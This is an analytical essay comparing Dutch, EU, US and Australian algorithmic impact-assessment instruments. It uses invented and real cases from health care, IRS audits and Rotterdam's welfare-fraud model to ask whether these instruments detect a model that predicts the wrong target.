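The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, or FRAIA, has no score. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021, and a second version came out in February 2026. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis et al., 2026) recommends that a group of four to seven people go through the questions under a chair. The group must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The suggested timetable is about five hours, plus legal research between sessions. The questions cover both hand-written rules and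 machine learning. The ministry recommends the FRAIA but has not made it compulsory in general. Central government departments agreed in 2022 to assess how new high-risk AI affects human rights, and they can use the FRAIA or a similar tool to do this.

The team begins the discussion by writing down the problem that prompted the project, then the main goal and any secondary goals, and later the legal basis for the task. In the second part, it explains why this type of algorithm suits those goals better than the alternatives. It must also identify the assumptions built into any hand-written rules and say which metric it will use to judge whether the algorithm is good enough, and why. In the third part, the team states when it would call the system a success and on what basis.

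The invented office would therefore write "stop fraud" under goals and probably "share of flagged cases with an error" under metrics. The same people could hear both answers in one two-hour session, which gives them a better chance of noticing the mismatch than a lone official filling in the Canadian form. But the metrics question doesn't refer back to the goals, so someone has to compare the two answers unprompted.

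The most direct question about evidence comes in the fourth part, on human rights. The team must look again at its goals and say whether the algorithm will almost certainly achieve them, or whether this is very unclear or unlikely. Teams can often skip this question, because they need to answer it only if the algorithm has a negative effect on a fundamental right and no specific legislation or case law settles whether that effect is justified. A team whose system infringed nobody's rights would not have to answer it, even if the system failed to achieve its goal.

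The question is there because human-rights lawyers ask whether an infringement is proportionate. Gerards and colleagues explain that a serious infringement is acceptable only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective, while a small improvement may justify a slight infringement. That is a sensible way to weigh rights, but it makes effectiveness a defence against a rights complaint, when every system should have to be shown to be effective.

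The form's accompanying guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, is more explicit. In it, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) write that the goal must be specific because the team will later have to test the algorithm's performance against it, and that the data must be "the right proxy" for whatever the system is supposed to identify. Their list of sources of bias starts with the chosen metric or proxy. For example, an organisation that estimates the risk of incapacity for work from interruptions in employment will give women higher scores, because women take longer leave when they have children. This example clearly describes a wrong target, but because it appears under bias, a team might look only for harm to a particular group.

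Some of the guidance could lead a team to record what the software does instead of what it is meant to achieve. It advises against stating the goal only as "protecting national security" and suggests adding something more concrete, such as automatically mapping and analysing indicators of terrorism risk at certain locations. If a team wrote down only the concrete version, the system would meet its goal simply by running. The guidance does say to include both, and a team would need the broader statement to notice that the indicators were poor.

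Another example repeats the invented office's mistake. To explain hand-written rules, the guidance describes a fraud-detection algorithm that flags a file for investigation if the submitted information contained more than three errors in the past year. The guidance doesn't discuss the difference between errors and fraud. The example is only meant to show what a rule looks like, but it also shows how easily a poor proxy can get into a document that warns about proxies elsewhere.

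### The European duty and its new date

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use most high-risk AI systems. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to the Article 27 duty, which covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

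The body using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise

None of these is the target, and none requires evidence that the system achieves its purpose. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider (the developer or vendor) intends for the system. A benefit office that bought a model "for identifying irregular applications" could describe a process in line with that purpose, even though the office's own goal was to stop fraud.

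The missing information should be in the provider's technical documentation, which Annex IV requires to state what the system "is designed to optimise for". Article 10 also requires providers of trained models to consider what their data are supposed to measure and represent. These are the most direct requirements about the target in any of these instruments. But the provider writes the technical documentation mainly for regulators, and the Act does not list that statement among the required contents of the instructions given to deployers. A department that buys a system may therefore have to ask the provider for the statement, while one that builds its own counts as both provider and deployer and would have both documents.

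The EU's AI Office must produce a template for the assessment, and could use it to require deployers to copy the provider's statement next to their own account of the goal. No official template was available when Gerards and colleagues wrote their guidance, so they marked the FRAIA questions that correspond to Article 27. A team that completes the whole FRAIA will write down considerably more about its objective than Article 27 requires.

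### The American memorandum

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI in US federal agencies. It requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys any "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Uses presumed to qualify include fraud detection in government services, so a US version of the invented office would normally have to complete an assessment.

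The memorandum lists what an assessment must contain but does not provide a questionnaire. An agency must state the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, supported by "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and compare the expected results with its existing processes. It must also summarise the data and explain why they are fit for the intended purpose. The comparison could reveal a wrong objective. Caseworkers at the invented office caught 160 frauds and the model caught 120, so a table with those two numbers would show that the model was worse at catching fraud. But the agency chooses the metric, and it could instead report that the caseworkers made 700 errors and the model made 400, or offer a qualitative argument with no numbers.

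M-25-21 is the only one of these instruments that uses the term "target variables". It requires agencies to update their assessments periodically, using "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". OMB does not define the term, and the list of required contents doesn't repeat it. On a generous reading, whatever a model predicts must correspond to something that matters outside the agency's files, which is close to requiring construct validity. But the phrase appears in a sentence about updating the assessment, so it may refer only to the measures that assessors use.

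The agency must appoint an independent reviewer from its own staff, someone who took no part in developing the system, to read the assessment. The reviewer identifies any concerns or gaps and sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer is well placed to ask what the model predicts, although the memorandum contains no instruction to do so.

The assessment requirement does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes it. An American equivalent of Universal Credit's income window would therefore need no assessment. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations, and the agency must then normally publish a summary of the reasons.

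Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the usual practices where practicable. The exemption is useful because some faults show up only in a live pilot. But it also lets an agency run the pilot before writing down what the system is for, so the agency can decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

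### Australia's federal tool

Australia's tool is the newest of the five instruments. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published its *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* on 1 December 2025, after 21 agencies volunteered to try an earlier draft in late 2024, according to the DTA's *About the AI impact assessment tool*. The Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool* states that non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the federal departments, must assess any use of AI that falls within the government's AI policy. The criteria for these uses, listed in the DTA's *Basic information*, include AI that may significantly affect the public without human review and AI designed to use personal or sensitive data.

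Purpose is the second of the tool's twelve sections. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Purpose and expected benefits* advises agencies to consider alternatives to AI, map the people whom the system may affect, and explain the expected benefits with those people in mind. An agency could do all three without naming the quantity that the system predicts. Comparing alternatives is the most likely of the three to expose a wrong target, but only if the agency compares how well each option achieves the goal, not just its cost or speed.

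### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | Goal | Target | Gap between them | Evidence that the target serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AIA | Project description, client needs and programme indicators | Not directly, though a description of the output may reveal it | No question | A forecast against programme indicators |
| FRAIA | Main and secondary goals, and legal basis | Not directly, though the choice of metric may reveal it | Why the type of algorithm suits the goals; the guidance adds that data must be the right proxy | Whether the algorithm will achieve the goals, a question that teams can often skip |
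| FRIA (Article 27) | The provider's intended purpose | Only in the provider's technical documentation | No requirement | No requirement |
| M-25-21 | Intended purpose and expected benefit | "Target variables", undefined | Whether the data are fit for the purpose | Metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with existing processes |
| Australian tool | Purpose and expected benefits | Not part of the guidance on alternatives, people affected or benefits | Not part of that guidance | An explanation of the expected benefits |

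The assessment forms are much better at recording a system's intended purpose than the objective it actually optimises. This may be because their designers were mainly concerned with harm to individuals, such as a person refused a benefit because of a biased score. That person has a recognisable complaint, but there may be no obvious victim when a programme optimises the wrong measure.

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

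In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) draw on the history of impact assessment in other fields to argue that "impacts" are constructs. Institutions agree to treat certain measurable effects as impacts so that they can evaluate harm and hold somebody responsible for it. What counts as an impact depends on who took part in the agreement, and they warn that agencies may settle on measures that make sense inside the organisation but are too distant from the harm people experience. They want affected communities and several kinds of expert to help define the impacts, and the measures to stay as close as possible to the harm, so adding a question about the target would not satisfy them.

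The Canadian score is itself a proxy for potential harm. If a family can't pay its rent because a system wrongly stopped its benefit, the form records this as one of four options, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", on a question about economic interests. The tool then adds those points to points for such things as the security classification of the data, and the data questions can contribute more to the total than the impact questions. A department can also lower the score by documenting safeguards, whether or not they work. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses the score to decide how many precautions a project needs, and a rough measure may be good enough for that.

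The invented office shows how a form built around impacts can miss a misaligned objective. The 40 additional frauds that caseworkers would have caught cost the public money but harm no particular client. The model also sends investigators to 580 people who made honest mistakes. The Canadian form asks about people "wrongfully included", but the office judges the model's flags by the same wrong target, whether an application contains an error. Since all 580 applications did, the office would count them as correctly flagged and not report the harm.

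The forms can at least make officials write down a system's purpose before they see any results. Once an office has published that its system exists to prevent fraud, it will find it harder to present 700 recorded errors as a success. An auditor, journalist or claimant can compare the stated purpose with the claimed success, even if the original assessor never did. A written purpose doesn't address Metcalf and co-authors' concern about who defines harm, but it is useful however that dispute turns out.

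How useful the statement of purpose is depends on its source, since one copied from the developers' own description would match the target even if the target were wrong. The FRAIA's question about legal basis offers some protection, because to answer it the team has to go back to the law that created the task.

Two more questions would cover most of what the forms leave out. What recorded outcome does the system predict or enforce? Which cases would score highly on that outcome without mattering to the purpose set by law? The invented office would have to answer "whether an investigation recorded an error" to the first and "honest mistakes" to the second. An official could write both answers without seeing any code, but someone would first have to ask the developers which data column they used.

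## What re-analysis of past data reveals about the target

Once officials know which column of data a model predicts, they can have it predict a different one and see whom it would select instead. Researchers have done this with American health and tax records, and journalists have run a related analysis of a Dutch welfare model. All of these systems were already in use, so the findings apply to checks before launch only if the organisation could have run the same test earlier with data it already held.

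### Comparing one target with another

The comparison has five steps:

1. State the goal as the law or policy gives it.
2. List the recorded outcomes that could serve as the target, including the one the system uses now.
3. Rank the same people by each outcome and take the same number from the top of each list.
4. Compare the people on each list, and how much each list contributes to the goal.
5. Change the assumptions, such as the budget or the cost of an investigation, and see whether the result holds.

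In the third step, an analyst can rank people by a model's prediction of the outcome or by the recorded outcome itself. Researchers call the second ranking an oracle, because no agency could know the outcome in advance. An oracle has no prediction errors, so if the oracles for two targets select different people, the difference comes from the choice of target. If a model and an oracle for the same target select different people, the difference comes from the model's prediction errors.

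The invented benefit office received 10,000 applications, of which 1,500 contained errors, and 300 of those errors were fraud. It could investigate 1,000 applications. With perfect prediction of fraud, it would find all 300 frauds. With perfect prediction of errors, it would investigate 1,000 of the 1,500 errors with no preference for fraud, and would find about 200 frauds. Its actual model found 120. A better model of recorded errors might find up to 80 more, but finding the remaining 100 or so would require a different target.

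### Cost and illness in American health care

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of need. American health systems use this commercial product to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Government agencies use similar products. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health.

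Researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They then compared the number of active chronic conditions among Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, these averages would have been about the same.

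A back-test against cost would not have revealed this, because *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that cost was predicted equally well for Black and white patients. The problem was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more.

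Obermeyer and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate how many patients this affected. They swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This rise is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what retraining the algorithm to predict illness would achieve, because the simulation used each patient's real health, which a model would have to predict, and deliberately swapped patients by race.

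According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer later confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version with a new target, a combination of cost and the number of chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

Both organisations could probably have found the problem before launch. The hospital held the diagnoses, laboratory results and bills, and the manufacturer was able to check the finding when asked. A hospital considering the product could have asked for scores on its past patients and counted their illnesses. But the algorithm predicted cost well, so the hospital would have needed some other reason to check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which uses this case as an example, now includes a question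 about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. None of the five government assessment tools covers this as directly.

The test may not need many patients either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the available data. It reports that this sample was enough for its method to identify the least biased target. However, the researchers already knew the answer, so the result doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a problem nobody had suspected.

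The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The programme should enrol the patients who would benefit most from it, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the sickest. Some very sick patients may gain little from another appointment. The comparison is good evidence that illness is a better target than cost for a programme based on need, but it can't show that illness is the best target.

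### Whether tax is missing, or how much

Some tax authorities have an unusual advantage in this work because they audit people at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. These audits include people whom no model would have flagged, so they largely avoid the problem of selective labels.

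Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare two targets: whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and the amount of the understatement. They trained models on each target, ranked taxpayers by the predictions and selected the top 0.644 per cent, the average audit rate in those years, which comes to about 1.1 million audits.

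| Target and method | Tax found per year | Audits that found no significant understatement | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is understated: simple model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether tax is understated: random forest | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| How much is understated: random forest | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
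| How much is understated: oracle | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The researchers trained a random forest, a flexible model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether tax was understated. It was right far more often than the simple model but found half as much money. It selected people almost entirely from the lower middle and middle of the income range, and nobody from the top fifth. When they trained the same type of model to predict the amount understated, it found more than three times as much money and shifted audits towards people with high incomes.

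Two invented taxpayers illustrate the reason. One has a 90 per cent chance of having understated their tax by $500, and the other has a 30 per cent chance of having understated it by $20,000. The IRS can expect $450 from the first and $6,000 from the second. A model that predicts whether tax is missing selects the first, while one that predicts the amount selects the second. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting is harder to predict among people with high incomes, so a model trained for accuracy will tend not to select them.

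Predicting the amount of missing tax also means auditing more honest taxpayers. With 1.1 million audits, the random forest that predicted amounts would put about 260,000 people through an audit that found nothing significant, compared with about 40,000 for the one that predicted whether tax was missing. An agency that mainly wanted to leave compliant people alone could reasonably prefer the second model. Officials can see from the comparison how much revenue they would lose by using that model, but they still have to decide whether avoiding those audits is worth the loss.

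The researchers also tested adding fairness constraints without changing the target. Requiring the random forest to catch the same share of non-compliant taxpayers at every income level reduced the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the model still selected too few people with the highest incomes. Changing the target brought the audits closer to the oracle's pattern and increased the tax found.

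The result changed when Black and colleagues fixed the money available for audits instead of the number of audits. They set the budget at $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on these examinations in an average year. Audits of the highest-income tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, which the IRS conducts by post. If auditors worked down each model's list until the money ran out, they would find $2.2 billion using the model that predicted how much tax was missing and $3.7 billion using the one that predicted whether any was missing. If they instead chose the taxpayers with the best predicted return for each dollar spent, predicting amounts would again lead to more, $21.1 billion against $19.0 billion. But under that rule, both models would select almost only people with lower incomes.

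An assessor who compared the two targets only under a fixed number of audits would therefore have recommended a change that could lose money in practice. The result also depends on how costs are estimated. Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used comprehensive internal accounts and found that an extra dollar spent on audits yielded more than $12 from taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes, but $5 from those below the median. Although the first study simulates an ideal choice of returns and the second estimates the yield of additional auditing, an agency should not conclude from the simulation that auditing poorer people is the best use of its money.

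### Missing tax and overclaimed credits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a target that reflected the government's own priorities, whereas a company chose the target in the health-care case. The study examined the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the incomes of low-paid workers. The credit is refundable, so people can receive it as a payment even if they owe no tax. According to public documents, the main IRS programme for auditing EITC claims looked for people who were not entitled to refundable credits, rather than for all the tax that claimants had failed to report.

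The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their method against records in which people had stated their race. Across about 148 million returns for 2014, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the EITC. The IRS audited about 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of other claimants.

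To find out why, they used data from random audits to simulate four ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. Each selected 1.45 per cent of claimants, the same share the IRS audited.

| Basis for choosing claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average understatement per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
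| All understated tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All understated tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Neither oracle makes prediction errors, but the disparity reverses when the target changes. The IRS would audit Black claimants more often than others if the target were overclaimed credits, and less often if it were all understated tax. Prediction errors also contribute to the disparity. The gap between the groups is 1.08 percentage points with the oracle for credits and 1.75 points with the model, compared with 1.96 points in the real audits. Better predictions could therefore narrow the disparity, but even perfect prediction of overclaimed credits would leave more than half of it.

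Elzayn and colleagues traced the effect to two kinds of error. Some claimants list a child they aren't allowed to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. Family structure may be one reason, since someone who lives with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child even if they help support the child. Other claimants run a business and report so little of its income that they appear to qualify for the credit. Those who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no such limit. On the returns selected by the oracle for all understated tax, overclaimed credits accounted for only $3,909 of the average $22,578 in understated tax.

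This is evidence of a misaligned objective only if the goal was to find unpaid tax. The IRS could answer that it also has to stop improper payments, which would make the target suitable. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2022, and that an average EITC audit takes only five hours. But according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The agency was free to choose, and comparing targets would have shown it the consequences of its choice.

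Targeting all understated tax instead of overclaimed credits would also have been expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The change would raise the share of audits involving such businesses from 3 to 93 per cent, and the total cost almost tenfold. The additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS has a limited number of trained examiners, so in the short term it would probably have to audit fewer claimants. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with the number of business audits held at its current level. The model for all understated tax then selected more Black claimants than in the first simulation, but still fewer than the model for overclaimed credits did.

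The IRS held the data for most of this work: the random audits, the returns and its own examiners' time sheets. Comparing the money found doesn't require information about race, so analysts could have seen the difference between $5,952 and $10,164 without the researchers' new statistical methods. The random audits could have informed any new model that the IRS introduced after 2014. But the agency has used statistical models to choose audits since the 1970s, and these audits can't show what it would have learnt before it adopted those earlier models.

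### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model and claimed in a white paper that such technology would produce "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, later obtained the model, its code and its training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they tested the model.

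The city had trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. They ran both through the model and compared the scores. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch were among the characteristics that raised scores.

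This shows that the model treated groups differently, but not that its error rates were unequal. To calculate error rates, the journalists would have needed to know how often investigators found fraud among the women and men whom the model flagged. The city refused to release that information, citing privacy. If women had committed fraud more often, their higher scores could have been accurate, although using gender this way might still be unlawful or unfair.

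The reconstruction doesn't show that the target was wrong either, because the journalists had no second measure of the goal to compare with the "yes fraud" label. There is reason to suspect it was, since Braun and colleagues report that small errors led to benefit cuts and large demands for repayment. If investigators recorded some honest mistakes as fraud, the label had the same flaw as the invented office's target. Officials could have checked by giving a sample of a few hundred "yes fraud" files to experienced investigators who did not know the model's scores, and asking them to mark which ones showed intent.

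The work did show that the model was weak. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random investigations would find fraud in 10 of every 100 cases, for example, investigations guided by the model would find it in 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated needlessly. Inaccuracy can come from poor data or from behaviour that is hard to predict, so it doesn't prove that the target was wrong. But it was a good reason not to use the model, and the city discovered it using only its own records.

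Rotterdam also had the means to find the unequal treatment. Its code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script. It later said that similar internal assessments had found bias it could not remove, and that it had suspended the model as a result. However, like other fairness checks, the script could not have shown whether the label meant fraud.

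The *fraudescorekaart*, an earlier Dutch tool, was a spreadsheet that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades to score benefit recipients for fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how its reporters rebuilt the calculation. The risk indicators included driving a taxi and living in a low-income neighbourhood. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have seen these indicators before using it, but testing whether taxi drivers on benefits commit more fraud would still require the results of investigations that did not depend on the score.

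### What an agency needs to run the comparison

The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of the goal that is better than the target. Official records often lack one, and what looks like one can be misleading. When the IRS sends a letter asking an EITC claimant for documents and gets no reply, it treats the silence as an admission that the claim was wrong. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 per cent of EITC audits by post ended with a finding against the claimant because the claimant didn't reply, the reply was inadequate or the letter never arrived. An analyst who used those results to measure wrong claims would find that postal audits were very effective, even if many of the claimants had been entitled to the money.

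Money found in an audit is also an incomplete measure of what audits achieve, because they affect how people behave afterwards. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits strongly improved people's later tax reporting, but that audits by post sometimes made it worse. A target based on money found this year would rate both kinds of audit equally if they found the same amount. An agency can detect the effects on later reporting in old files if it follows the same taxpayers for several years, but it can't use those files to learn how people would respond to an untried selection rule.

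An agency without a good measure can create one by closely examining a sample of cases. The sample size needed depends on the question. If the invented office reviewed 200 of the model's flags, it would expect to find about 24 frauds and 116 honest mistakes, which is enough to see that the model mostly finds mistakes. Showing that caseworkers are better at finding fraud would take a larger sample. The office would expect 32 frauds in 200 of their flags, and a difference of eight could easily be chance. To be reasonably confident, it would need to review roughly all 1,000 of the model's flags and all 1,000 of the caseworkers'.

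To avoid selective labels, the sample must also include people whom the current system would not select. Rotterdam's training data covered only people the city had already investigated. The IRS solves most of this problem with random audits, which made up about 2 per cent of its audits for tax year 2014. Random audits still miss some of the evasion by people with very high incomes. They also subject people who are not suspected of anything to a demanding examination, which a welfare office may find harder to justify than a tax authority does.

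Finally, re-analysis requires some access to the system. The hospital comparison relied mainly on scores and medical records, so an agency that buys a model can learn a good deal without seeing inside it. It could ask the vendor to score a set of past cases before signing the contract. Testing a different target is harder, because the agency needs either the vendor's help or enough data and skill to train its own model.

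Outsiders are much less able to do this kind of re-analysis. Lighthouse Reports made over 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. The journalists got the training data only because the city had accidentally left it in the code of a web page. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) also describes this accident. The tax researchers had access because the Treasury and the IRS worked with them, but they were still not allowed to publish how the IRS selects returns. For most government systems, only the agency could compare targets before launch, and it may not want to discover that it chose the wrong one.

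## What happens when people carry out assessments

The forms show what assessors must write down, and old records show what they could have found with the right data. There is much less research on what people notice when they work with a form and a description of a system. The people studied so far include students, Dutch officials, small technology companies and residents of a Californian city.

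### Concerns follow the prompts

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports an experiment run in one 80-minute university class in March 2023. The 38 students, who had taken an introductory course in machine learning, worked in teams of three or four, with students playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and someone representing users. Each team filled in one of three forms: the Canadian AIA, a trial form from the US CIO Council (a body of federal chief information officers), or the template Microsoft uses for its own products. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot as a general-purpose tool, and the other half assessed it as an interviewer that screens job applicants.

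Students answered the same questions about risk before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call the numbers suggestive. Every team had a form, so an hour's conversation without one might have led to the same changes.

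The new concerns that students listed are more informative than the averages:

| Form | Students | Change in concern about generative AI | Change in responsibility assigned to machine-learning experts | Some of the new concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CIO Council | 12 | +0.42 | +0.17 | Effects on children |
| Canadian AIA | 12 | +0.08 | +0.42 | Audit trails, economic effects of automation |
| Microsoft | 14 | +0.43 | +0.21 | Stereotyping, job losses |

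Five students who used Microsoft's template, which included stereotyping in its questions, listed it among their top three issues afterwards, and nobody else did. Several students who used the US form became worried about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the Canadian form did most to raise students' sense of experts' responsibility because it has the most detailed questions on safeguards.

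If new concerns come largely from the form's questions, officials who complete the Canadian AIA, which doesn't mention the target, will probably have more to say about audit trails afterwards but nothing new about what the system predicts. They might even say less about it. The study's questionnaire had room for three issues, so a new concern had to displace an old one. Before seeing any form, one student in the hiring group wrote that applicants could game the interviewer with "relevant but uninformative key words". That comes close to naming a wrong target, since the system would be rewarding vocabulary when the employer wants ability. Johnson and Heidari don't report whether the student still listed the problem afterwards.

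Adding a question about the target would help, but perhaps less than its author hoped. Nine of the 14 students who used Microsoft's template left stereotyping out of their top three issues. They may have noticed it and thought other issues mattered more, but an official could also notice a wrong target and decide that other issues mattered more.

Companies responded to prompts in a similar way. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes a trial in which ten AI companies, most of them European, each assessed one of their own products under a draft law written for the trial. Working from the legal text alone, most companies found risks in how their product functioned, such as biased data or poor performance. Far fewer considered its effects on people's lives or on society. In the fourth week the organisers gave them a playbook with a step-by-step method, a list of values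 and a list of possible harms, and all the companies then said they would revise their assessments. Evo, which makes pricing software, thought of a risk to shoppers' personal autonomy after reading about autonomy in the playbook.

A wrong target may fit neither of those two kinds of risk, so an assessment can miss it. Feedzai, one of the companies, assessed a system that detects fraud in bank account applications. It listed the risks of refusing honest applicants, unequal access to banking and loss of privacy, but not the possibility that cases recorded as fraud were something else. The company may well have checked its records for other reasons, but the draft law required only that the data be sound and representative. Accurate records of honest mistakes could pass that test even if the mistakes were counted as fraud.

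The trial is weak evidence that the playbook improved anything. Facebook, which had an interest in how governments regulate AI, initiated the trial and helped to run it. The companies reported their own progress, and those that said they would revise an assessment may not have done so. Before they saw the playbook, 60 per cent had already analysed the root cause of the change their software would bring, and 40 per cent had considered the consequences of their own safeguards. All the published percentages for these steps are multiples of 20, so they may describe only five companies.

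### Tools that suggest harms

Software can also supply prompts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI), distinguishes tools that use a language model to make up examples of harm, such as AHA!, from tools that show developers news reports about related systems, such as BLIP. A news report could help developers notice a wrong objective. For example, a developer who read about the health-care algorithm that predicted cost might check what their own model predicts.

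In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps groups carry out impact assessments. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the possible effects of an AI system, sorted them and proposed safeguards, some with the assistant and some without. The assistant improved the quality of the results for a chatbot companion but made little difference for software that allocates donor kidneys. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be of limited use for tasks that need deep expertise. Spotting a wrong target in a benefit system is probably such a task, because it requires knowing the law and how investigators fill in their files.

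The kidney example would have suited a test of detection, since the proposed formula for ranking kidney patients had a known fault in its objective. But the study instead measured qualities such as how plausible and unusual the suggestions were. One of its brainstorming methods was a "futures wheel", in which participants write a development in the middle of a page and keep asking what would happen next. The development was that the AI system had become mainstream, so participants spent their time on what would follow from its use and had no particular reason to ask what it was optimising.

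Other evaluations test whether an assessment looks thorough. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared a new template with an existing one, using an app meant to improve meetings as the example, and found the new report more complete. A complete report is useful to a regulator, but the invented benefit office could produce a very complete one on a model that predicts the wrong thing.

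### What assessors know and when they know it

Many of the students complained that they had too little information. Their one-paragraph description of the product included nothing about its training data or design, because Johnson and Heidari wanted to imitate the stage when a product is only an idea. One team said it had made a lot of assumptions about how developers would build the chatbot and what people would use it for. The description didn't specify a target, so no team could have found a wrong one in it.

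*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of the first version of the FRAIA, which Dutch public bodies including the tax authority, the education inspectorate and several municipalities carried out in 2023. Almost all of them chose an algorithm that they had already built or were already using. By then the details are known, but changing the target is expensive. However, one outside developer warned that a team that starts early has to answer questions before the project is clear enough to answer them properly. Carrying out the assessment twice, as the Canadian directive requires, is a sensible response, provided that somebody compares the two sets of answers.

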